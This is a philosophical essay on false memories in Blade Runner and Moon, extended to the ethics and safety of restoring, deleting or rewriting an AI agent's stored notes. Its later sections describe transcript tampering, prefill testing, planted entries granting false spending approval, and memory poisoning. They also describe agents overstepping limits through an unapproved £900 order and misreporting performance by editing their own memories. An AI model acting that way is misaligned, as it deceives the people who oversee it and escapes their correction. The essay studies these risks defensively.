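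Schwitzgebel and Garza reject a similar argument about killing. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide to spend their money on a boat, and because they can't easily find anyone else to look after him, they kill him painlessly. They claim that he has nothing to resent, because they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen. This claim is monstrous, because having a child commits his parents to looking after him, and they can't cancel that commitment by pointing out that he needn't have existed.

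The company's excuse fails for the same reason. Once a Sam is awake, nothing the company does can change the fact that he has existed. Yet it jams his calls to Earth and plays him Tess's old messages, including one with an odd cut just after she mentions Eve's birthday. It could stop on any of about a thousand days, and he would still be himself if he knew the truth. So the company commits a new wrong each time it acts to keep him deceived, whatever we think of the original implant.

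Tyrell does much less to maintain Rachael's false belief. He knows about her suspicions, but when she tries to talk to him after Deckard's test, he won't see her. His silence wrongs her every day only if he has a duty to correct her. He probably does, since he caused the belief and she has few other ways of finding out.

But suppose Tyrell had died at the moment Rachael first woke, and nobody else at the company knew what he had done. Nobody would be lying to her each day, but she would still go through life believing in a mother she never had.

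### Wronged without being worse off

James Woodward separates wrongs from harms with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. In the same way, Tyrell might have violated Rachael's right not to be deceived about her own life, even if the deception left her better off.

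Parfit doubts that this works when the supposed victim has no regrets. If someone would gladly accept what happened, she may in effect have waived the right, much as we assume an unconscious patient would agree to urgent heart surgery. Rachael never says whether she would rather have had no childhood memories. But a surgeon can't repair a heart without operating, while Tyrell could have given her the memories and told her the truth about them. David Velleman argues that someone who is glad to have been born hasn't thereby given up a claim to decent circumstances. Rachael could likewise be glad she exists, and even fond of her memory of the spider, and still object that nobody told her whose memory it was.

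A right of this kind may condemn too much. Critics raise the case of an enslaved couple whose child is sure to be born a slave. It seems harsh to say that they wrong the child just as Kavka's couple do. *Moon* raises a similar problem when the newer Sam has GERTY wake another clone, who will presumably believe the same false past. An account based on exploitation can distinguish the newer Sam from the company, which would profit from the new clone's ignorance for three years. He is trying to save two lives, and he then exposes the scheme. But he uses the new clone as a decoy, and his first plan was to leave the clone in the crashed rover. The emergency may excuse the newer Sam, but the new clone could still complain.

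Other philosophers keep the idea of harm but define it without comparing the victim's life with an alternative. Seana Shiffrin says that if someone drops a gold bar on your head as a present, they harm you even though you end up richer. Elizabeth Harman counts an act as harmful if it causes a bad state, such as pain, discomfort or disease. Her account covers the older Sam's grief when he learns about Tess, but not his contented years, because being happily mistaken isn't on her list of bad states. We could add false beliefs about one's own life to the list, though critics already ask how anyone should decide what belongs on it.

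Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that a maker can wrong a being by shaping its desires. He starts from a story by Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing student, into sharing the drive of her industrious colleague Ann. Ann seems to run her own life and Beth no longer seems to, although their minds are now much alike. The dean overwrote Beth's earlier desires, but Bales argues that a being with no earlier desires can also lack autonomy, if it has its desires because they serve its maker's interests.

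Bales is writing about machines that would be happy to serve, while the Sams want to go home. But Lunar Industries gave them that wish because it keeps them working, so they seem to meet his condition. He assumes rather than proves that a person's history matters to autonomy, and he thinks a being might keep its autonomy if its maker chose its goals for the being's own good. His argument therefore counts more against the company's use of the memories of Tess than against false memories as such.

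### Rachael and Roy Batty

Rachael is the only character in *Blade Runner* whom anyone describes as having implanted memories, and no line in Netrunner's transcript mentions a childhood for Batty. According to his file, he began life on 8 January 2016. He dies in November 2019, so he has less than four years to remember, and he seems to have lived through all of them himself. As he dies, he tells Deckard about attack ships burning near Orion and says that such moments will be lost "like tears in rain".

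Batty loses a true past and Rachael has a false one, but we can't use them to decide which is worse, because Batty's life has gone much worse than hers for reasons that have nothing to do with implants. He was a combat slave with a fixed lifespan. She works in Tyrell's headquarters, and in the original release Deckard says she has no termination date.

Rachael's false past causes her a kind of trouble that Batty never has. After she learns that her memories were implanted, Deckard slams his door to stop her leaving and tells her to kiss him. She starts to say she can't rely on something, and Netrunner takes the missing words to be "my memory". She might simply be frightened of him, but she has good reason to wonder which of her feelings are hers. Batty weeps over the body of his lover, Pris, and gives no sign of wondering whether the love is his own.

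On the roof, Batty regrets not only the years he won't have but also that nobody will remember what he saw. Tyrell's company had copied his niece's childhood memories, so it could perhaps have copied Batty's memories into another replicant. Batty would still have died, but the other replicant would have had quasi-memories of the ships. Unless someone told that replicant the memories were Batty's, though, they would have given the replicant a false past.

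### The false past and the other wrongs

| | False past | Forced labour | Short life | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachael | Yes | Unclear; she works for her maker | No, in the original release | The police want her dead, but she escapes |
| Roy Batty | None that the film mentions | Yes, in combat | Four years | Deckard tries, but Batty's lifespan runs out |
| The Sams | Yes | Yes, unpaid | They fall ill after about three years | The company incinerates them at the end of their contracts |

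Tyrell gives Batty something like the non-identity defence of his short life. "You were made as well as we could make you," he says. If that were true, Batty would not have missed out on a longer life. But Bryant says that the designers limited the replicants' lifespan on purpose, so Batty has a complaint that doesn't depend on anything he remembers.

To consider the false past apart from the clones' other mistreatment, suppose Lunar Industries gave up mining and woke one healthy clone in a comfortable house on Earth, with a pension and the original Sam's memories. Nobody would make him work or plan to kill him. On his first morning he would go looking for Tess. He would have far less to complain about than the clones in the film, but he could still complain that the company had made him love a family who had never met him, and had let him think they were his.

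In *Moon* the false past also prevents the Sams from resisting the other wrongs. Batty, in *Blade Runner*, knows that he is a slave with four years to live, so he helps to steal a shuttle, finds Tyrell and demands more life, though he doesn't get it. The clones before the older Sam, by contrast, climbed into the pods that burned them because they thought they were going home.

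## Restoring and rewriting the past of an AI agent

Lunar Industries has to alter a human brain to change what a Sam remembers, but someone may only have to edit a text file to change an AI agent's record of its own past. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with a language model choosing actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. People who run agents sometimes restore them to an earlier state or edit their records, for example to undo a mistake, protect someone's privacy or test how an agent behaves.

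### Where an agent keeps its past

An agent can carry its past in four places.

- Trained weights are the numbers inside the model that developers adjust during training. They hold its general knowledge and habits, and they usually stay the same while the agent works.
- The current transcript is the text the model reads before each step, including its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions.
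- Stored notes are entries the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.
- A written self-description sets out the character its owner wants it to have. The software loads it at the start of every session.

An agent's weights most resemble factual memory and skill. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, writes that most AI models at the time had little ability to record what they did and look it up later. An agent's record of particular events is therefore mostly in its transcript and notes.

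The transcript can determine what a model has chosen. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which two models had to make a secret choice from a list. Neither model had a hidden choice before one appeared in the text, because every run that reached that point had the same transcript and left the model in the same state. When the researchers added a line saying the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9 per cent of its probability on 8. When they let the model pick at random and wrote its pick into the history, its later answers matched that pick about 99 per cent of the time, and its explanations were also consistent with it.

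Notes are the easiest part of an agent's past to control. DeChant points out that researchers can't yet reliably remove information from a model's weights, and that an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact. But the agent's own history is rarely written down anywhere else. Someone who controls its notes is in a similar position to Lunar Industries, whose clones can't call Earth to check their memories.

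### Four ways to change the record

To restore an AI agent to a state it was once in, its owner puts back the notes, transcript and self-description from that time, along with the weights if those have changed. In Total Recall, bringing back Hauser would have destroyed Quaid, but an agent's owner can copy its latest state before restoring an older one, so the latest state doesn't have to be lost.

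Deleting an entry from the agent's notes is erasure. If the entry comes from the middle, the result is also an edited state, even though nobody has added anything false, because the agent never had the later entries without the deleted one.

Altering an entry usually amounts to replacement, but correcting one that was wrong from the start is a repair.

Finally, someone can supply a transcript of events that never occurred. This is insertion if the agent already has a past, and it resembles implantation at creation if a new session starts from the invented transcript. Safety researchers do this often. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes prefilling, in which testers write part of a model's output themselves and let the model continue from there. This lets them see what a model would do after it had begun something harmful, a situation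 that is hard to bring about naturally.

DeChant thinks users should also be able to give an agent records of episodes it didn't go through, as examples to copy or as warnings. If another agent did go through them, the records are like quasi-memories.

### Ten days at a bakery

Suppose an agent buys ingredients for a bakery owned by a woman called Irena, and writes one note a day.

1. Listed the suppliers and their delivery days.
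2. Irena wants to approve any order above £500.
3. The usual mill has raised its prices.
4. Agreed a discount with the dairy.
5. Irena asked for quotes from other mills.
6. A new mill, Harrow, has offered cheap flour. The offer ends tomorrow.
7. Ordered £900 of flour from Harrow without asking Irena, because the offer was about to end. The flour arrived damp and unusable.
8. Irena is angry about yesterday's order. Ask her before paying any new supplier.
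9. Opened a claim with the bank for the £900.
10. Ordered £300 of flour from the usual mill, because the Harrow flour had to go in the skip.

Irena could restore the agent to the end of day six, delete day seven, or rewrite day seven to read: "Ordered £900 of flour from Harrow with Irena's approval. It arrived in good condition."

| Change | True entries left | False entries | What is now false or out of date | Later notes that stop making sense |
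|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the end of day six | 6 | 0 | That the Harrow offer is still open; that nobody has ordered flour this week | None, because none remain |
| Delete day seven | 9 | 0 | Nothing | Days 8, 9 and 10 refer to an order that has no entry |
| Rewrite day seven as a success | 9 | 1 | That Irena approved the order; that the flour was good | Days 8, 9 and 10 contradict day seven |

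Restoring day six removes the most. The agent loses its memory of the mistake, along with the new rule about suppliers, the bank claim and the latest flour order. The remaining notes are consistent and were true when the agent wrote them, but they are four days out of date. Like the older Sam, who still thinks of Eve as a small child, the agent starts counting from the wrong day. It might order flour that is already on its way. It is also back in the situation where it made the mistake, with a cheap offer about to end and no record of what happened last time.

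Deleting the entry for day seven leaves a gap that is easy to notice. The agent could work out much of what is missing, because the entry for day eight mentions an order that made Irena angry, day nine's includes the amount and day ten's includes the name of the mill. To hide the mistake completely, Irena would have to delete or trim those three entries as well.

Rewriting day seven loses the same true entry as deleting it, as in Marta's matched pair of cases, but here the false entry also contradicts the next three. The agent has to explain why the owner approved an order and was angry about it the next day. It might withdraw the bank claim, since the flour was apparently fine, or buy from Harrow again. Irena could prevent this by rewriting days eight to ten too, but then the notes would contain four false entries and no reason to avoid Harrow.

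An agent could also rewrite its own memory of day seven. DeChant warns that an agent that is rewarded for good performance and reports its performance from memory may find it easier to change the memory than to perform better. He therefore thinks agents should not be able to edit their memories once formed.

For the bakery, the best course is to leave day seven alone. If the agent had to go back to day six for some other reason, such as a corrupted file, Irena could add one true note about the flour and the orders since then. The agent would then have six days of its own notes and a short report of the rest.

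### Restoring only the self-description

Irena's agent keeps its notes in one file, so it is easy to see what must be restored. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested restoring an agent's visible self-description while leaving its accumulated memories in place.

The test used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Its self-description contained instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version contained instructions to be concise and decisive and to keep caveats to a minimum. In the memory phase, a simulated team repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent decided whether to store each exchange. Tallam compared four conditions: the careful description without memories, the edited description without memories, the edited description with memories, and the careful description restored with the memories kept.

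The agent then faced five tasks with incomplete information, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment or install an urgent security patch. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Acts quickly | Thorough | Aware of uncertainty | Shows the edited character | Fits its current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful description | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
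| Edited description | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the careful description didn't fully restore the careful behaviour. Tallam measures this with a hysteresis ratio, which is the change that remains after the reversal divided by the whole change. The score for the edited character had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell back only to 5.4, so the ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, meaning about two-thirds of the shift remained. The ratio depends on the behaviour measured, and is 0.65 for acting quickly and 0.94 for thoroughness.

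Tallam calls the result preliminary. The experiment used one family of models and five hand-written tasks, and it changed only text, not weights. It also needed a comparison with an agent that kept the careful description throughout and stored the same requests for speed. One of those requests was to remember that speed mattered more to this team than completeness, so an agent that stays brief afterward may be doing what its users want. The experiment gives some evidence that memories can outweigh a self-description, but it can't show that the memories preserved the *edited* character.

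Tallam also offers a formula for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee. It multiplies how often the part changes, how strongly it affects later behaviour and how hard its changes are to undo, then divides by how easily people can inspect it. Using illustrative values rather than measurements, Tallam scores the self-description 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights that change while the agent runs 0.90. The ranking is plausible because anyone can read a self-description and restore the old one, whereas reading a memory doesn't reveal how much it influences an agent.

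Hauser's fighting skills also survived his change of identity. Restoring Irena's agent to day six would therefore mean restoring its notes as well as its self-description, and its weights too if it had learned from its own work.

### Whether models notice

Irena's agent might accept a rewritten entry as its own or treat it as suspect. Several recent experiments altered what a model had supposedly said or thought, but none altered notes that an agent had kept between sessions.

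Wang and colleagues began with harmless preferences, such as whether a model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings, then wrote text in its name that favoured the other answer. They put this text in its reasoning, at the start of its reply or in an earlier turn of the conversation. When the researchers asked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions as not its own, and it never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompts, it caught 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

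Models also went back to their usual answer without identifying the insertion. When the researchers invented an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but accepted the turn as genuine in 28 per cent of cases. Returning to the usual answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed anything, since a person who is sure she once said she loved blockbusters may now pick indie games because she has changed her mind.

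In a test of 14 models on ordinary conversations, the models almost never mentioned a replaced turn when researchers simply asked them to continue. When asked to tell original turns from replaced ones, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did fairly well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Models often relied on superficial cues, such as style. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 used hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. If the bakery's agent has the same bias, it would accept a false record of success on day seven more readily than a false record of failure.

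In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 language models with public weights 100 simple questions and replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word such as "canoe" as they wrote. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and reads back what it has written, so a researcher can swap a word before the model reads it. The models' predictions became less certain after the swaps in every case, and most answers turned incoherent or fixated on the odd word. But the models said that a word had been swapped in fewer than one reply in a thousand. When they remarked on the word, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or an error in the question. One apologised for writing "rowboat", which it had never chosen.

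These models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and other language models judged the replies. Newer and larger models might do better. Still, the false explanations these models gave resemble those that people give. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, then secretly presented the other one as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps.

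Wu then told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, because their real choice was still in the transcript. The other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When Wu removed the models' reasons and left only their choice, four models became much easier to mislead, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. This suggests that an agent's written reasons partly protect it. If Irena altered the outcome on day seven but left in the explanation about the offer ending, the agent could check the outcome against that explanation. Without the explanation, it might accept the false entry.

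All these researchers changed text, but Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also changed the model's internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he asked Claude models to name a word that came to mind, forced a random word into the reply, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually said it was an accident. But when he added the internal pattern for that word to the models' processing of the earlier text, they often accepted the word and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no such effect, so the models seem to have checked the word against a record of what they had been about to say.

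Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to think of a food and forced its answer to begin with haggis, the model could report that someone had supplied the opening. It stopped reporting this when they replaced its stored response to the question with its response to a request to describe haggis. The prompts were very simple, and the researchers don't know how such recognition works in agents, whose transcripts mix their own output with a lot of other text.

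A tampered transcript supports a memory from outside, as Rachael's photograph does, while Lindsey's procedure is closer to the implant itself. An agent that reads its notes in a new session is worse off than either of Lindsey's models, because it has no trace of what it meant to do on day seven. It can only judge whether the entry looks like something it would have written.

### Repairing a corrupted agent

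If an agent can't tell which of its notes are genuine, the people who run it need to be able to remove the false ones. Suppose someone with access to the bakery's system adds an entry on day four: "Irena has approved all orders up to £5,000." The agent never received such approval, so deleting the entry removes nothing from its real past.

According to DeChant, such entries could be dangerous because language models learn from examples in their transcript, and many bad examples can override the limits that developers trained into them. Episodes that an agent recalls from memory could have the same effect, whether an attacker planted them or they collected by accident. True episodes can also mislead an agent. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from next door, misses that the owner asked first, and later lets itself into the neighbour's flat.

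An attacker's entry may also affect later ones. By day nine, the bakery's agent might have noted that Irena trusts it with large purchases. Deleting the entry from day four would leave that conclusion in place. Tallam's experiment, though limited, suggests that this is a real danger. The safest repair is to restore the notes from day three and then put back the later entries that don't depend on the false one. This takes more work than deleting a line, but it is much easier than anything a surgeon could do for Quaid, because Irena can read every entry.

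The robot's case is different because its memory of the sugar is accurate, even though it causes trouble. Its owner could delete the memory, but the robot would learn more if she added the missing fact that she had asked the neighbour's permission. Replacing the memory with a false one would only make the robot's next mistake harder to explain.

### If the agent has moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as a person's do. Nobody has shown whether any AI agent has moral status, and some arguments drawn from the films depend on this question more than others.

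If the agent has moral status, the argument from truth applies to it fairly directly. Rewriting day seven would deprive it of truthful living, while leaving a gap would do so less or not at all. The argument from consent also applies, and it is easier to act on than in the films, because Irena can ask her agent on day ten whether it objects to losing day seven. Its answer wouldn't settle much, though, because developers may have trained it to be willing, much as Cohaagen would have made Melina content. Models also readily abandon a choice under pressure. When Wu pressed thirteen of them to do so, the median model did 91 per cent of the time.

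The agent's silence afterwards would be even weaker evidence, because most models don't mention tampering unless asked and tend to invent harmless explanations for what they notice. Rachael's silence in *Blade Runner* was weak evidence too, since she didn't complain until she knew her memories were implanted.

Arguments about survival apply less neatly to an AI agent. Restoring day six removes four days of memories, which is a small loss of connection on Parfit's theory because the agent's character lies mostly in its weights. It is closer to GERTY losing a day than to Quaid losing his life. If Irena keeps a copy of day ten, it does the agent no good unless someone runs it. If she later ran both versions, there would be two agents with six days in common, like two Sams who share memories of a marriage but not of their time on the Moon.

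Giving a model an invented transcript raises the problem of beings made with false pasts. A tester may start a model from a record in which it has already lied or stolen. If the model could feel guilt, it would be like Locke's innocent man who is conscious of another's crime, except that nobody committed the crime. The non-identity defence is weak, because the same model could have started without the record. The tester has a better excuse than Tyrell, because she wants to find out whether the model is dangerous before it can hurt anyone. She could also tell the model the truth at the end of the test, as Greene's researchers did, but the session would then close and the model would have no chance to use it.

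If the agent has no moral status, most of these arguments fail. Losing day seven doesn't harm the agent, its consent isn't needed, and a false entry deceives it only as a wrong map deceives a satnav. But other people still have claims. Irena's accountant may ask the agent about the £900 and receive a false answer. A customer whose address is in the notes has an interest in what happens to it, as Tess does in copies of her marriage. An edit can also destroy evidence, as in Kolber's hospital example.

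Rewriting an agent's memory therefore remains worse than deleting it, even if the agent is only a tool with no conscious experience. An agent with a gap in its memory can't answer the accountant, but one with a false memory of success will tell him that Irena approved the order. It would support the cover-up as reliably as Marta does when she remembers a quiet week.

### Honesty towards AI systems, and the sceptics

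Some developers have started to treat their conduct towards AI systems as an ethical matter. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have. The constitution says that Anthropic cares about being honest with Claude but has to weigh this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous to try for real.

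The promise about weights covers only one of the four places where an agent keeps its past. If Irena's agent ran on Claude, Anthropic could preserve the model indefinitely and the record of the ten days at the bakery could still disappear, because it is in her files. The statement on honesty is more relevant to rewriting, but it lets the developer decide when a test justifies a false transcript.

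Developers have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to be honest with a model about its past. If they often falsify what it reads about that past, it has less reason to rely on what they write when it matters, such as an instruction to stop. Constant suspicion would also cause problems. When Wang and colleagues warned models that someone might have inserted text, the models caught more insertions but also disowned more of their own text.

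Wang and colleagues mainly worry that a model that recognises an invented transcript may behave well because it knows it is being tested, and that its developers could then overestimate how safe it is. Some of these tests would be useless if developers were completely honest with the model. Developers could reasonably keep using invented transcripts for testing and still refuse to falsify the notes of agents doing real work, since the needs of testing don't justify deception there.

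Sceptics think that honesty towards software is a misplaced concern. Mustafa Suleyman, who was running Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that there was no evidence that AI systems were conscious, and that developers should avoid building ones that seem to be. Doubts about whether AI agents have memories also support the sceptics. DeChant mentions that Endel Tulving, the psychologist who distinguished episodic memory from factual memory, described remembering as conscious awareness of the past. On that view, an agent's notes are records, like a ship's log, and not memories.

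DeChant prefers a definition of episodic memory that leaves out experience. Under it, an agent has episodic memory if it can combine what happened, where and when. Experiments suggest that scrub jays can do this with food they have hidden. The definition is useful for deciding how to keep agents safe, but it doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong, because an agent could meet it without having any interests that an edit could damage.

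The experiments on tampering don't resolve the sceptic's doubts either. Opus 4.6 disowned almost every programming transcript that Wang and colleagues showed it, including most of its own successful ones. A model's "that wasn't me" is therefore poor evidence that tampering has injured a self. Cetoli doesn't assume that the models he tested can experience anything, but still finds "something unseemly" in altering a thought as the model writes it. That is a feeling rather than an argument, but it may be a sensible one while the question is open, since we lose very little by not falsifying an agent's notes.

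### A visible note that something changed

When accountants find a wrong figure in the books, they leave it and add a correcting entry, so that anyone can see what happened. Someone who runs an agent could do much the same with its memory. If an entry has to be removed, she could leave a note in its place: "Irena removed the entry for day seven on day eleven. It concerned an unapproved order. Ask her for details."

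Such a note is the counterpart of a disclosed implant. It lets the agent ask about a gap it might not otherwise notice, and it explains why Irena was angry on day eight. If she had a reason to change the entry instead, a note could tell the agent that she wrote the current text. The evidence that this would affect behaviour is indirect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a language model tended to stick to an answer it had already given, but this bias nearly disappeared when the researchers told it that another model had written the answer. If the agent knows that Irena wrote the success recorded for day seven, it may give that entry less weight than one it wrote itself.

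The note has to be specific, as K's case shows for implanted memories. A general warning that someone may have edited the notes could lead the agent to throw out accurate entries along with altered ones, as Wang's warned models did. A note beside one entry, with a date and a name, casts doubt only on that entry.

A note can also be faked. The person who added the false approval on day four could as easily write that Irena had removed the spending limit. DeChant's rule that agents can't edit their own memories wouldn't prevent this, and his view that users should have complete control over those memories would let a dishonest owner change the notes without leaving a trace. A separate log of every change, which neither the agent nor its usual owner can alter, would protect both the agent and anyone who relies on its account of events.

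Sometimes the note left after a memory is deleted should record only that an entry was removed, and when. If a customer asks the bakery to forget her address, a note that repeats it would defeat the purpose, and a note that quotes an attacker's instructions could lead the agent to follow them again.

An implanted memory remains after its owner learns of the implant, as Rachael's memory of the spider does. But once Irena corrects a false entry in her agent's notes, the agent's next session won't remember a successful order, unless the agent has copied the false success into other notes or learned from it. If she kept the original entry, she can restore the agent's record of day seven word for word.
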